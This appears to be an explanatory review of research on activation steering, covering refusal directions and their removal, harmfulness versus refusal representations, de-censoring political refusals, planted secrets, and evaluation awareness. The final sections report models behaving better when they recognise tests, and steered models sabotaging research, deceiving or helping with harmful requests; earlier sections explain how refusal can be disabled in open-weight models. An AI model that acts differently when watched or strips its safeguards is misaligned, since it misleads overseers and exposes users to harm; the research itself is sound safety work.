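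The directions differed more in what the refusals said. A direction for questions that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't, and one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Directions from safety prompts produced refusals that mentioned harm and illegality.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a small core of features active across all kinds of refusal, along with many others specific to one or a few kinds. Steering with the refusal features increased refusal, while steering with random features had a much weaker effect. On this account, most of the directions cause refusal because they contain enough of the shared core, and the rest of each direction affects the wording.

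#### How much do the similarities show?

Cosine similarities of around 0.5 could arise without a shared core, because Joad and colleagues built ten of the 11 directions by subtracting the average activation for the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose two kinds of refusal have average activations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have nothing in common, and the harmless average is (0, 0, 1). Subtracting gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5 that comes entirely from the harmless prompts. The steering and autoencoder results are therefore better evidence for a shared core than the cosine similarities are.

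*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing refusals on safety grounds with refusals because the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and giving each kind its own matched controls. For example, one prompt might ask for an invented person's phone number and another for a real private individual's, each paired with a similar request that the model could properly answer. The study used 213 such sets of four prompts.

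The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, across three models and versions of them that Son and colleagues had trained further. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals.

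The parts specific to each kind of refusal separated sharply only in the last few layers. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In one of their examples, steering along the knowledge-specific part produced a refusal that focused more on uncertainty, and steering along the safety-specific part produced one that focused more on safety. This fits the proposed order, but the main evidence for that order is a comparison of activations at different layers. That comparison doesn't establish that the early signal is a decision in any stronger sense than making refusal more likely.

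#### Different vectors, shared connections

Researchers can also test whether refusal vectors work alike by tracing their effects through the model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha compared three kinds of vector in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (April 2026). One was a difference in means, and the other two were trained on examples. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42.

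Cheng and colleagues looked for each vector's circuit, the set of connections between attention and feed-forward parts that carried its effect. To test a circuit, they let the steering vector change only the connections in it and held all the others at their unsteered values. For the difference-in-means vectors, roughly a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect, as measured by next-token scores.

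The circuits for the three kinds of vector overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%. So vectors that look different can act through nearly the same connections, at least when added at the same layer.

The vectors seem to work mainly by changing what information attention heads pass on, rather than which earlier tokens the heads take information from. When Cheng and colleagues kept the choice of tokens at its unsteered values, the success rate of steering changed by only about 9 percentage points on average. It changed by 64 points when they instead kept the information being passed on at its unsteered values.

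Some of the overlap may come from the task. Each vector was meant to turn an answer into a refusal or a refusal into an answer, and all were added at the same layer, so their effects had to reach the same kinds of output through the same remaining layers. A shared route doesn't mean that the model normally starts every refusal in the same way. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal and steered each model at only one layer.

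Together, the studies suggest that refusal is more complicated than the original title implies. Several signals can lead to refusal, and they share much of the route to the output. A single direction can therefore control refusal, even though it leaves out many of the differences between refusals.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A vector computed from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts could represent the harmfulness of the request, the coming refusal or both, because a safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing harmful prompts that a model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers.

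Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by looking at harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that they refused. They studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the model's answer, after the formatting that marks the end of the request.

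At the end of the request, the model's activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. By the last token before the answer, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. A model might therefore represent "How do I kill the lights in my room?" as harmless and still refuse it.

This could be just a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. They made one difference-in-means vector for harmfulness from the end of the request and another for refusal from just before the answer. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Both could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, at each vector's best layer, the harmfulness vector did so in 94% of cases and the refusal vector in 100%. The harmfulness vector was much less effective in the other two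 models.

To find out whether the vectors worked for different reasons, the researchers asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, instead of asking it to carry out the request, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly" if it makes the model treat the request as harmful, but the answer should stay "No" if steering only makes the model more inclined to refuse.

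| Steering on a harmless request | When the model has to carry it out | When the model has to say whether it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usually answers | "No" |
| Towards harmfulness | Refuses more often | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Towards refusal | Refuses more often | Generally stays at "No" |

This is good evidence that the vectors affect different things. The harmfulness vector made the model say yes here but refuse in the ordinary task, so a general push towards negative replies can't explain both effects. The refusal vector's effect is harder to interpret, since "No" was already the correct answer and might also be used in a refusal. Zhao and colleagues also found that, for harmful requests, reversing the harmfulness vector changed the answer to "No", while reversing the refusal vector did not.

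Cheng and colleagues describe refusal and harm as more entangled. Through particular attention heads, their refusal vectors favoured both words connected with refusal, such as "forbidding", and words connected with harm, such as "malignant". But they built the difference-in-means vectors by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, which should pick up both concepts, so a vector could contain some of each even if the model represents them separately.

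#### What stays after a model stops refusing

Zhao and colleagues also trained models to accept harmful requests, then measured how closely the activations on such requests resembled those on other harmful requests. The resemblance hardly changed, even though the models now answered. This suggests that the training changed how the models used the information that a request was harmful more than whether they represented it.

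They call the measure the model's belief that a request is harmful, but like a probe's reading, it doesn't show that the model uses the information. They report that their measure of refusal also changed little after the same training, even though the models had stopped refusing. So the internal sign of refusal can remain measurable after it has lost its usual effect.

The harmfulness reading may still be useful for detecting attacks. Zhao and colleagues used it to classify requests and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. In Qwen2, the reading identified 75% of harmful requests that had got past refusal through persuasion, compared with 18% for Llama Guard. When attacks placed the request inside a prepared template, the reading identified 54% and Llama Guard 91%. Information about harm can therefore remain in the model after some bypasses, but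 it isn't reliable for detecting all of them.

### What the measurements leave out

Researchers often count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This is quick, but an answer without such a phrase may still be a refusal or nonsense. Arditi and colleagues therefore also used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether each answer was safe, though neither score measures whether the answer is correct.

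The results can differ in several ways:

| Reply to a request that the model should refuse | Refusal phrase found? | Likely harmfulness rating | Does it do what the user asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises and then answers in full | Yes | Unsafe | Perhaps |
| Declines in unusual words | No | Safe | No |
| Writes incoherent text | No | Often safe | No |
| Gives confident but false instructions | No | Unsafe | No |

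A phrase count would record the last three replies as successful bypasses, although none of them gives the user what they wanted. A harmfulness classifier would flag the false instructions as unsafe, which may be reasonable for a safety test, but it wouldn't show that they don't work. To learn that, someone has to check the answers against known facts or try them out.

*Beyond a Single Direction* found phrase counts less reliable for its reasoning model than for ordinary chat models, and used a different score based on Arditi and colleagues' work.

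Tests also need to include requests that a model should answer. Joad and colleagues included harmless prompts and found that steering towards refusal made the model refuse nearly everything. With only harmful prompts, the steering would have looked like a great improvement in safety. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on code generation, likewise lists separate tests for compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones and whether the code works.

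Even a complete set of behavioural tests can't show why a model has stopped refusing harmful requests. The model may no longer recognise them as harmful, or it may recognise them and fail to act on it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, although they need different remedies. A developer would need more or better safety data in the first case and a way to restore the link between recognition and refusal in the second. The researchers tried to tell the cases apart with an internal probe but withdrew the result because they didn't consider the probe reliable enough.

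### What follows from a bypass

The experiments show most clearly that refusal can be disabled while leaving most of a model's knowledge and abilities intact. Arditi and colleagues tested models on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics before and after disabling refusal. In the largest model from each family, no score changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. Across all the models and a wider set of tests, nearly all the changes were within the margin of error, and the exceptions were in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B.

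Safety training taught these models to refuse without removing the general knowledge and skills they would need to answer. This matters for anyone who releases an open-weight model, because a person who runs a copy can disable refusal and still have a capable model. The experiments don't show that a model has any particular piece of dangerous knowledge, since a test of school mathematics can't reveal that. Some developers filter training data to keep such knowledge out, and if they succeed, disabling refusal won't supply it.

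#### Is the model without refusal the real one?

Making a model answer a request that it would normally refuse doesn't reveal a hidden wish to answer, or a truer model underneath. Arditi and colleagues also made Gemma refuse to discuss yoga, but that doesn't mean Gemma secretly believed yoga was dangerous.

Removing refusal also does not return a model to its state before safety training. Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues (2024) showing that pretrained models already refuse a substantial number of requests, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them. Safety training seems to have strengthened this existing tendency to refuse. A chat model with refusal disabled therefore keeps the rest of its later training but lacks a tendency that even the pretrained model had to some extent.

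A steering vector that bypasses safety training can still reveal what a model is able to do, which is often what matters for safety. Similarly, a vector that makes a model write like a pirate shows that the model had already learned something about how pirates talk.

#### Is refusal all that safety training taught?

Besides refusal, safety training can affect a model's honesty, its tone and how it explains a risky subject. A model that stops refusing might still add warnings or correct a false assumption in the question. The refusal rate doesn't measure these behaviours, so a fall in the rate can't show that they have gone.

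Some evidence suggests that other effects of safety training can remain when refusal is disabled. Arditi and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which disabling refusal didn't seem to change the model's general personality in conversation. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that information about harm can remain as well. Some refusals can also persist. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction based on safety prompts, models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories for missing information and abilities.

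Refusal isn't completely separate from a model's other traits. Li and colleagues found that vectors for apparently unrelated traits can shift refusal, and disabling refusal can affect how truthful a model is.

#### Are the answers correct?

Arditi and colleagues found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently after they disabled refusal, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest models. They suggest this is because the test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. A model that had learned to avoid or qualify certain claims might now repeat them.

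However, some of the loss comes from the choice of direction. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the difference in means with their own directions, which they had optimised to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. Removing their directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less on average. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the score was 61.1 without intervention, 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction removed and 56.7 with theirs removed. Both interventions reduce refusal, so answering more requests can't fully explain the larger loss with the difference in means.

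A model whose refusals have been bypassed can answer fluently and still be wrong. This applies to political subjects it used to avoid as much as to dangerous requests it used to refuse. The fact that the model used to withhold an answer isn't evidence that the answer is true.

#### Are models behind a company's interface equally exposed?

A customer who can only exchange text with a company's model can't make these interventions. The company can also screen requests with a separate classifier, but someone who runs their own copy of a model can leave the classifier out.

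Keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe. Text alone can sometimes get past refusal, and in a small experiment by Arditi and colleagues, it did so while reducing the component of the model's activations along the same direction they had used for steering. An attacker might also develop text on an open-weight model and try it on a closed one, although they say it is unclear how well such attacks transfer. They tested no proprietary models and warn that their findings may not hold for those or for larger models. To learn how exposed a company's model is, a researcher has to test it with the same access as its users and with any filters in place.

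## Does steering past censorship reveal what a model knows?

Open-weight models from several Chinese developers avoid certain political subjects as well as dangerous ones. Such a model may respond to a question about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 by refusing, changing the subject or stating something false. De-censoring means changing a model so that it answers questions its developer trained it not to answer, and steering is one way to do it. If the steered model gives a different account, that account may come from information stored in the model, or it may be made up.

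Here, a model knows a fact if its parameters hold enough information for it to produce the fact more often than it would by guessing.

### Why researchers use censored models

Researchers testing a method for finding withheld knowledge need a model that is withholding some, and they usually make one themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model behaved as though the user was female but denied knowing this.

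The researcher knows exactly what such a model is hiding, but models in ordinary use may not withhold things in the same way. Developers released censored models for people to use, not as test cases, and anyone can check the facts these models leave out against newspapers and histories published elsewhere.

Counting refusals misses some of these omissions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that four Chinese models often deflected political requests without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so an auditor who counted only refusals would underestimate the censorship in Chinese.

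### What steering brought out

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested steering and several other methods on 90 questions about 12 subjects, including Tibet, COVID and the Great Leap Forward. They began with 960 questions and selected those that Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered least accurately. They scored a refusal halfway between a false answer and an accurate one, so the final set favours questions that drew false statements over questions that the model always refused.

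To collect reference facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that discusses these subjects freely, answer each question 20 times. They split the answers into individual facts and kept the more than 1,500 that recurred and that another company's model rated correct. For a question about what led to the writer Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008, the reference facts include that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms, and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired the manifesto.

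Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, answered each question ten times. An automatic judge identified refusals, scored the accuracy and completeness of each answer from 0 to 100, and recorded whether it mentioned, omitted or contradicted each reference fact. The steering vector was a difference in means that represented giving true rather than false information, computed from data unrelated to the censored subjects.

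| Method | 32B: facts mentioned | 32B: answers contradicting a fact | 8B: facts mentioned | 8B: answers contradicting a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 44.9% | 36.6% | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| Steering towards truth | 61.8% | 24.8% | 23.0% | 46.4% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 61.2% | 23.4% | 24.5% | 57.8% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 57.2% | 35.2% | 17.3% | 36.2% |
| Truthful examples in the prompt | 72.3% | 20.7% | 33.7% | 48.4% |
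| Training on general honesty data | 55.4% | 32.9% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for reference | 82.0% | 3.9% | 82.0% | 3.9% |

Steering raised the judge's score from 42.8 to 59.5 in the larger model and from 17.2 to 25.9 in the smaller one, compared with 94.0 for GPT-4.1 mini. Examples in the prompt worked better than steering on the larger model, and honesty training worked much better than steering on the smaller one.

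The smaller model also shows that a model can answer more often without answering more truthfully. Removing the refusal direction cut its refusals from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the share of answers that contradicted a fact rose by 12 percentage points. Part of this rise is automatic, because a refusal can't contradict anything. If the percentages count refusals in the total, the share of non-refusals that contradicted a fact rose from about 55% to 58%, so the model mostly answered more often, with similar accuracy. By the same calculation, steering towards truth lowered that share from 55% to 51%.

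The results don't apply to every Chinese model. An online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* lists Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax as censored. It reports that GLM, MiMo and Kimi scored well without any intervention, though Kimi showed some signs of censorship. Casademunt and colleagues also tested three much larger censored models, but only with methods that work through text. These methods raised the judge's score for DeepSeek-R1 from 15 to at least 77. It is not yet known whether steering would do as well on models of that size.

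### Recall or guessing?

A true and specific answer that appears only under steering suggests stored knowledge, because a guess at a detail would probably be wrong. For example, a steered model that mentions unasked that Charter 77 inspired Charter 08 is unlikely to have guessed it, but it could have inferred from the question that the police detained Liu for his political views. A fluent answer with no checkable details is almost no evidence of knowledge.

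Counting correct answers before and after steering can mislead. Suppose a developer trains two models not to discuss bridges. A researcher asks each model what year each of 100 bridges opened, with four years to choose from. Without steering, each model declines 80 questions and gets 14 right and 6 wrong. With steering, both answer all 100, and neither changes its answers to the 20 questions it answered before.

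| | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right among the 80 new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, untouched | 80 | 14 | 6 | – |
| Model A, steered | 0 | 34 | 66 | 20 (25%) |
| Model B, steered | 0 | 64 | 36 | 50 (62.5%) |

Steering increases true and false claims in both models. Model A's right answers more than double, but it got 25% of the new questions right, which is no better than picking one of four years at random. The increase therefore may not reflect recovered knowledge.

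Let g be the chance of guessing right and r the share of questions on which the model recalls the answer. If it guesses on all the others, then

share right = r + (1 − r)g, so r = (share right − g) / (1 − g)

For model A, r = 0. For model B, r = (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. Model B recalled the answers to about 40 of the 80 questions and guessed 10 of the other 40 correctly.

To tell the two models apart, the researcher needs to know g, the rate at which the steered model guesses correctly. The unsteered model can't provide this baseline because it declined the questions. When a model answers in its own words instead of choosing from four options, the researcher has to measure g. She could ask the steered model about bridges that opened after its training data ended and see how often it names the right year. These questions should be as easy to guess as the originals so that the comparison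 is fair.

Comparing a steering vector with a random control vector of the same size tests whether the vector's direction matters, which bears on how steering works rather than on what the model knows. If the random vector also brought out true details much more often than guessing would, the model would still have had to store those details. Casademunt and colleagues tried adding random noise to the activations, and it had very little effect.

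#### How the censored models compare

Casademunt and colleagues don't report how often the models guess, but their count of contradictions partly makes up for the missing rate. They also pooled each model's ten answers to a question and checked whether the answers mentioned each fact more often than they contradicted it. For the larger model, steering raised the share of facts mentioned more often from 68.8% to 84.9% and lowered the share contradicted more often from 22.2% to 9.9%. A model that was only guessing more freely would normally mention more facts and also contradict more. For the smaller model, the first share rose from 26.5% to 39.5% and the second fell from 43.8% to 37.0%, though that fall is small compared with the margin of error.

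Steering could produce the same pattern by making the model more likely to criticise the Chinese government. Many of the reference facts are unflattering to the government, so such a model would mention more of them and contradict fewer, including some that it had never learned and could only infer from the question. A researcher could test this by asking about equally unflattering events that never happened. If the steered model supplies details of those too, steering has made it more critical, and its true answers are weaker evidence of recall.

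Some of the best evidence that these models know the facts comes from runs without steering. The unsteered Qwen3-32B mentioned more than two thirds of the facts more often than it contradicted them. When Casademunt and colleagues showed it its own answers as though another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones as deceptive and only 8% of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1 mini flagged 90% and 6%. Qwen may partly have recognised the tone of official statements, but it seems to contain information that conflicts with its answers to users.

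That still doesn't mean the model believed the true account and hid it. A model trained on both official and independent histories can store both. Steering may change which one it repeats, much as a vector can create a behaviour that the model had shown no tendency towards.

### Can the vector supply the facts?

Casademunt and colleagues argue that the recovered facts must come from the model, since none of their methods used data about the censored subjects. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) gives this some support. It compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, and another model scored how well each answer showed the target behaviour.

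| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful tendencies such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of person, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked as well as prompting for traits but far worse for public figures. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a model's dispositions but can't add knowledge about a person's life. If they're right, a vector for truthfulness is very unlikely to supply the date of an arrest, and a model that gives the date under steering probably already had it stored.

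The support is limited, however. Bas and Novak scored role-play rather than recall, so a steered model could lose points for failing to sound like Curie even if it got her discoveries right. Steered answers also scored 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and incoherence alone could spoil an impersonation. Bas and Novak steered only one fairly small model, at a single layer.

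Their result also rules out only the vector as a source of facts, since the model can still invent them. When Bas and Novak steered towards hallucination, the hallucination score was more than 60 points higher than with prompting. Unlike a truthfulness vector, that vector was meant to cause false claims, but it shows that steering can produce a lot of invented detail.

A fact that doesn't appear under steering may still be in the model. Llama did well as Marie Curie when the prompt named her, so it had the knowledge the role required, but steering didn't bring out a convincing Curie.

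*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) reports a failure of this kind. Sanchez tried steering a small Qwen3 model with 30 combinations of layer and strength, and none made it prefer any of five true statements to the false alternatives. A small network attached to the model did make it prefer all five, but Sanchez had trained that network on the same statements, so its success doesn't show that the model knew them either.

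Sanchez also found that Qwen3-8B-Base favoured the true statement for 8 of 9 neutral items but only 1 of 5 provocative ones. He takes this as a sign that the model suppresses the same knowledge when the wording is more heated. However, the items differ in content as well as wording. The neutral item on Tiananmen is about the use of troops in 1989, while the provocative one is about later censorship of it, and the model may have learned more about the first.

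### Natural secrets and planted ones

Researchers usually plant a secret by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples about one subject. This can make the secret unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Some had learned false facts about baking cakes, for example, and one had learned to express a love of cats.

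Researchers ran each model and its original version on random web text, recorded the activations at the first few tokens, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference reflected the subject of the model's training, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When they added the difference to the activations of the model trained to favor cats, a joke about a barista and a physicist became one about "cozy cat coffee".

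Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models with five further exchanges. The best agent without the activation results identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

The researchers suspect that the traces come from a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can improve its predictions by favouring cakes in every context. In two of the three models they examined, removing the direction made predictions worse on the training data and better on ordinary text, as would be expected from overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though some models then learned the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a pretrained model into a chat model left few or no traces.

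A method that finds a planted secret may therefore be detecting a side effect of the planting. This is probably less of a problem for censorship, because developers train it into a model along with many other things, but Minder and colleagues didn't test censored models.

Planted secrets do have one clear advantage, because the researcher who trained the model knows what she taught it. With a censored model, she can look up what happened in 1989, but she has to infer whether the model ever learned it. If steering brings out nothing, she can't tell whether the method failed or the model never learned about the event.

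### An audit or a removal of restrictions

Steering past censorship can help auditors check a model. Users of a censored model often can't tell that it has left something out, and a polite deflection is harder to notice than a refusal. An auditor can compare steered and unsteered answers with independent sources to show which subjects the model misstates and whether it can answer more accurately. The steered answers need just as much checking, because Casademunt and colleagues found that some remained false even with the best methods. They also cite Rager and colleagues, who found that political refusals persisted even in models that others had released as "decensored", so those models need auditing too.

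From the developer's point of view, the same intervention lets an outsider remove a restriction it added on purpose. The arithmetic is the same whether the rule is against discussing Tiananmen or against helping with a weapon. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) report in *Refusal Steering* that they removed a model's political refusals while it continued to refuse harmful requests, and that the same technique can add political refusals. Calling one restriction censorship and another a safeguard is a judgement about the subject matter that can't be made from the activations.

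## Can steering show how a model behaves when it does not think it is being tested?

Before releasing a model, developers often test how it behaves in invented scenarios. For example, the model might play an office assistant that has a chance to delete evidence of its own mistakes. These tests are meant to predict how the model will behave with real users, but it may recognise a scenario as a test and behave better for that reason. Its good behaviour is then weak evidence of how it will behave outside the test.

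Models' awareness of being tested has already made some results hard to use. According to Fortune (2025), the outside testing organisation Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of the tests. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is Anthropic's published account of how it tested the model. In the quoted passage, Anthropic withholds the full results for three kinds of scenario because the model so often said that they were tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment at all, for the same reason.

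Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 was aware of being tested at significant rates and did not always say so.

### The missing comparison

Ideally, a tester would run the same scenario twice, once with the model believing it was a test and once with the model believing it was real. Telling the model that the scenario is real may not work, since it could take that as another sign of a test. Researchers therefore try to get the second run by steering. They make a vector from the difference between prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtract it while the model works through the scenario, which Anthropic calls inhibiting the vector. If the model misbehaves more often, the increase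 is an estimate of how much its good conduct depended on recognising the test.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. The vector must capture the model's belief that it is being tested, not just the vocabulary of testing. Subtracting it must leave the rest of the model, including its safety training, mostly unchanged. The steered model must also resemble the deployed one, which handles real requests with unaltered activations.

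A researcher can check these assumptions together if she already knows how a model behaves outside tests. Suppose she trains a model to end letters with "Yours faithfully" when it sees signs of a test and with "Cheers" otherwise. She then gives it a test and subtracts the test-awareness vector. If the letter ends with "Cheers", steering has recovered the behaviour she trained for ordinary use. She needs to make the vector from prompts unrelated to letters, because otherwise she might just be steering towards the word "Cheers".

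A success would show that the method can work. But Minder and colleagues found with planted secrets that narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. A habit that a model picked up during ordinary training might therefore be harder to bring out.

According to Heidari and colleagues' summary, *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that intervening on activations can weaken evaluation-aware behaviour and shift a model's outputs towards those it would give in deployment. Anthropic later used the paper's prompts to make some of the vectors for its own tests.

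### Does the vector capture the belief?

Heidari and colleagues rebuilt Hua and colleagues' vector in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a user's request and once as part of an evaluation. They then tested whether the resulting direction, used as a probe, could distinguish 100 real user requests from 100 prompts in an honesty test.

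At the best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 for every model, meaning that it correctly ranked a randomly chosen real request and test prompt more than 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, the probe ranked them in the wrong order more than half the time.

The real requests and the test prompts also differed in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues think the probe is unlikely to rely on these differences, because the prompts in each of their pairs matched closely. Close matching reduces the risk, but a direction made from matched pairs can still respond to the exam-like style of a test question. Heidari and colleagues cite a warning by Devbunova (2026) that prompt format can make this kind of probe give misleading results.

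The probe's readings were only weakly related to whether the models' answers showed awareness of a test. Heidari and colleagues collected three answers to each of 1,000 test prompts and had another model score each answer from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed this awareness. In every model, at least 93.9% of answers scored 0. The correlation between the probe's reading and the score stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

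Steering activations towards the "evaluation" side raised the average score by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the results were irregular, and some combinations of layer and strength produced empty answers. Safety testers need to steer the other way, but this didn't consistently lower the score, since it was already close to zero. A vector made from prompts about evaluators might also get a model to talk about evaluation without changing how it treats the scenario. The experiment measured only what the models said about tests, not how well they behaved.

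A probe could already separate tests from real requests in the pretrained Olmo model, so a model may learn this distinction before any safety training. The first round of training on example answers made the distinction clearer. The direction then barely changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 between later versions.

Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's automated audits, where another model plays a user and tries to draw out bad behaviour, 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns showed some sign of awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company, the tool found awareness in seven (roughly 0.3%), and the model never mentioned it.

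That difference suggests the model represents the audits as more test-like than ordinary work. But Anthropic also made a probe from prompts with and without statements that a test was under way, and the probe's readings correlated only weakly with the tool's. If two methods for detecting the same belief often disagree, a researcher can't be sure that a vector from either method captures that belief.

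### Anthropic's experiments

#### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports the experiment in most detail. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that, as training went on, sparse autoencoder features for fake or fictional content became more active on the misconduct tests, and the model's behaviour on those tests improved. They wanted to know whether one change had caused the other.

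They inhibited 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features connected with fakery, fiction or being tested, and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts. The main test was a set of 100 scenarios in which the model had a chance to do something clearly wrong.

| | Said it was a test | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unsteered | Over 80% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, awareness vectors inhibited | Less often with every vector | 0% to 5% with most vectors, 8–9% at most |
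| Sonnet 4.5, ten random features inhibited | Slightly less often | 0% |
| Sonnet 4, unsteered | – | About 11% |

The random features are a good control because they show that pushing activations this far doesn't by itself cause misbehaviour. However, Anthropic matched their length only to the other sparse autoencoder features. The four vectors from pairs of prompts varied in length, so the random features are not a same-size control for them.

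The effect depended heavily on the scenario. In a test of whether the model would sabotage research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, or one to a few runs out of 50. Misbehaviour stayed at zero in a test involving financial crimes, but the unsteered model had called that scenario a test only 10% of the time. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering than the final one, and with some vectors it misbehaved more than Sonnet 4.

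Anthropic also steered the model during its automated audits. Several vectors increased misbehaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. The model became more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but did not start pursuing bad goals of its own. In general, the less often it mentioned being tested, the worse it behaved. Anthropic points out that an internal sense of being in a test could lead the model both to mention the test and to behave well, or that mentioning the test could itself lead it to behave well.

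The researchers then tested whether the features matter without steering. They looked at runs of the earlier version of the model in which it hadn't mentioned a test. The features' activity predicted which of these runs would go wrong only slightly better than chance, so the features explain very little of the ordinary variation in the model's behavior.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also improved in ways that don't depend on recognising them. It added that this dependence needn't involve scheming, since noticing a test might remind the model of its principles.

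#### Later models

Anthropic suspected that training on scenarios like those in its misconduct tests taught the model to recognize the tests, so it stopped doing this for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic then repeated the steering experiment on Opus 4.5, and later on Claude Opus 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview. For the last two, it used a new control made from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

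| Model | Change in misbehaviour during audits | Effect of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Modest increase with most vectors | Similar but weaker |
| Opus 4.6 | Moderate increase with one of four vectors | Much smaller than for that vector |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Moderate increase with all three vectors | Small or not significant |

In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, most of the increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Mythos Preview's deception scores also rose a little, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions in the later Claude Opus 4.7, but called it modest overall.

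The vectors differed in how well they worked. In Opus 4.6, the effective vector contrasted testing with having a conversation. Two vectors made from Hua and colleagues' prompts had much less effect, although they were meant to represent nearly the same thing.

Anthropic takes some reassurance from comparisons with its other models. For example, steered Mythos Preview still behaved better than unsteered Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 could recognise the tests, and may have behaved better than it otherwise would have because of that. Comparing how the two models behave when neither suspects a test would require steering both.

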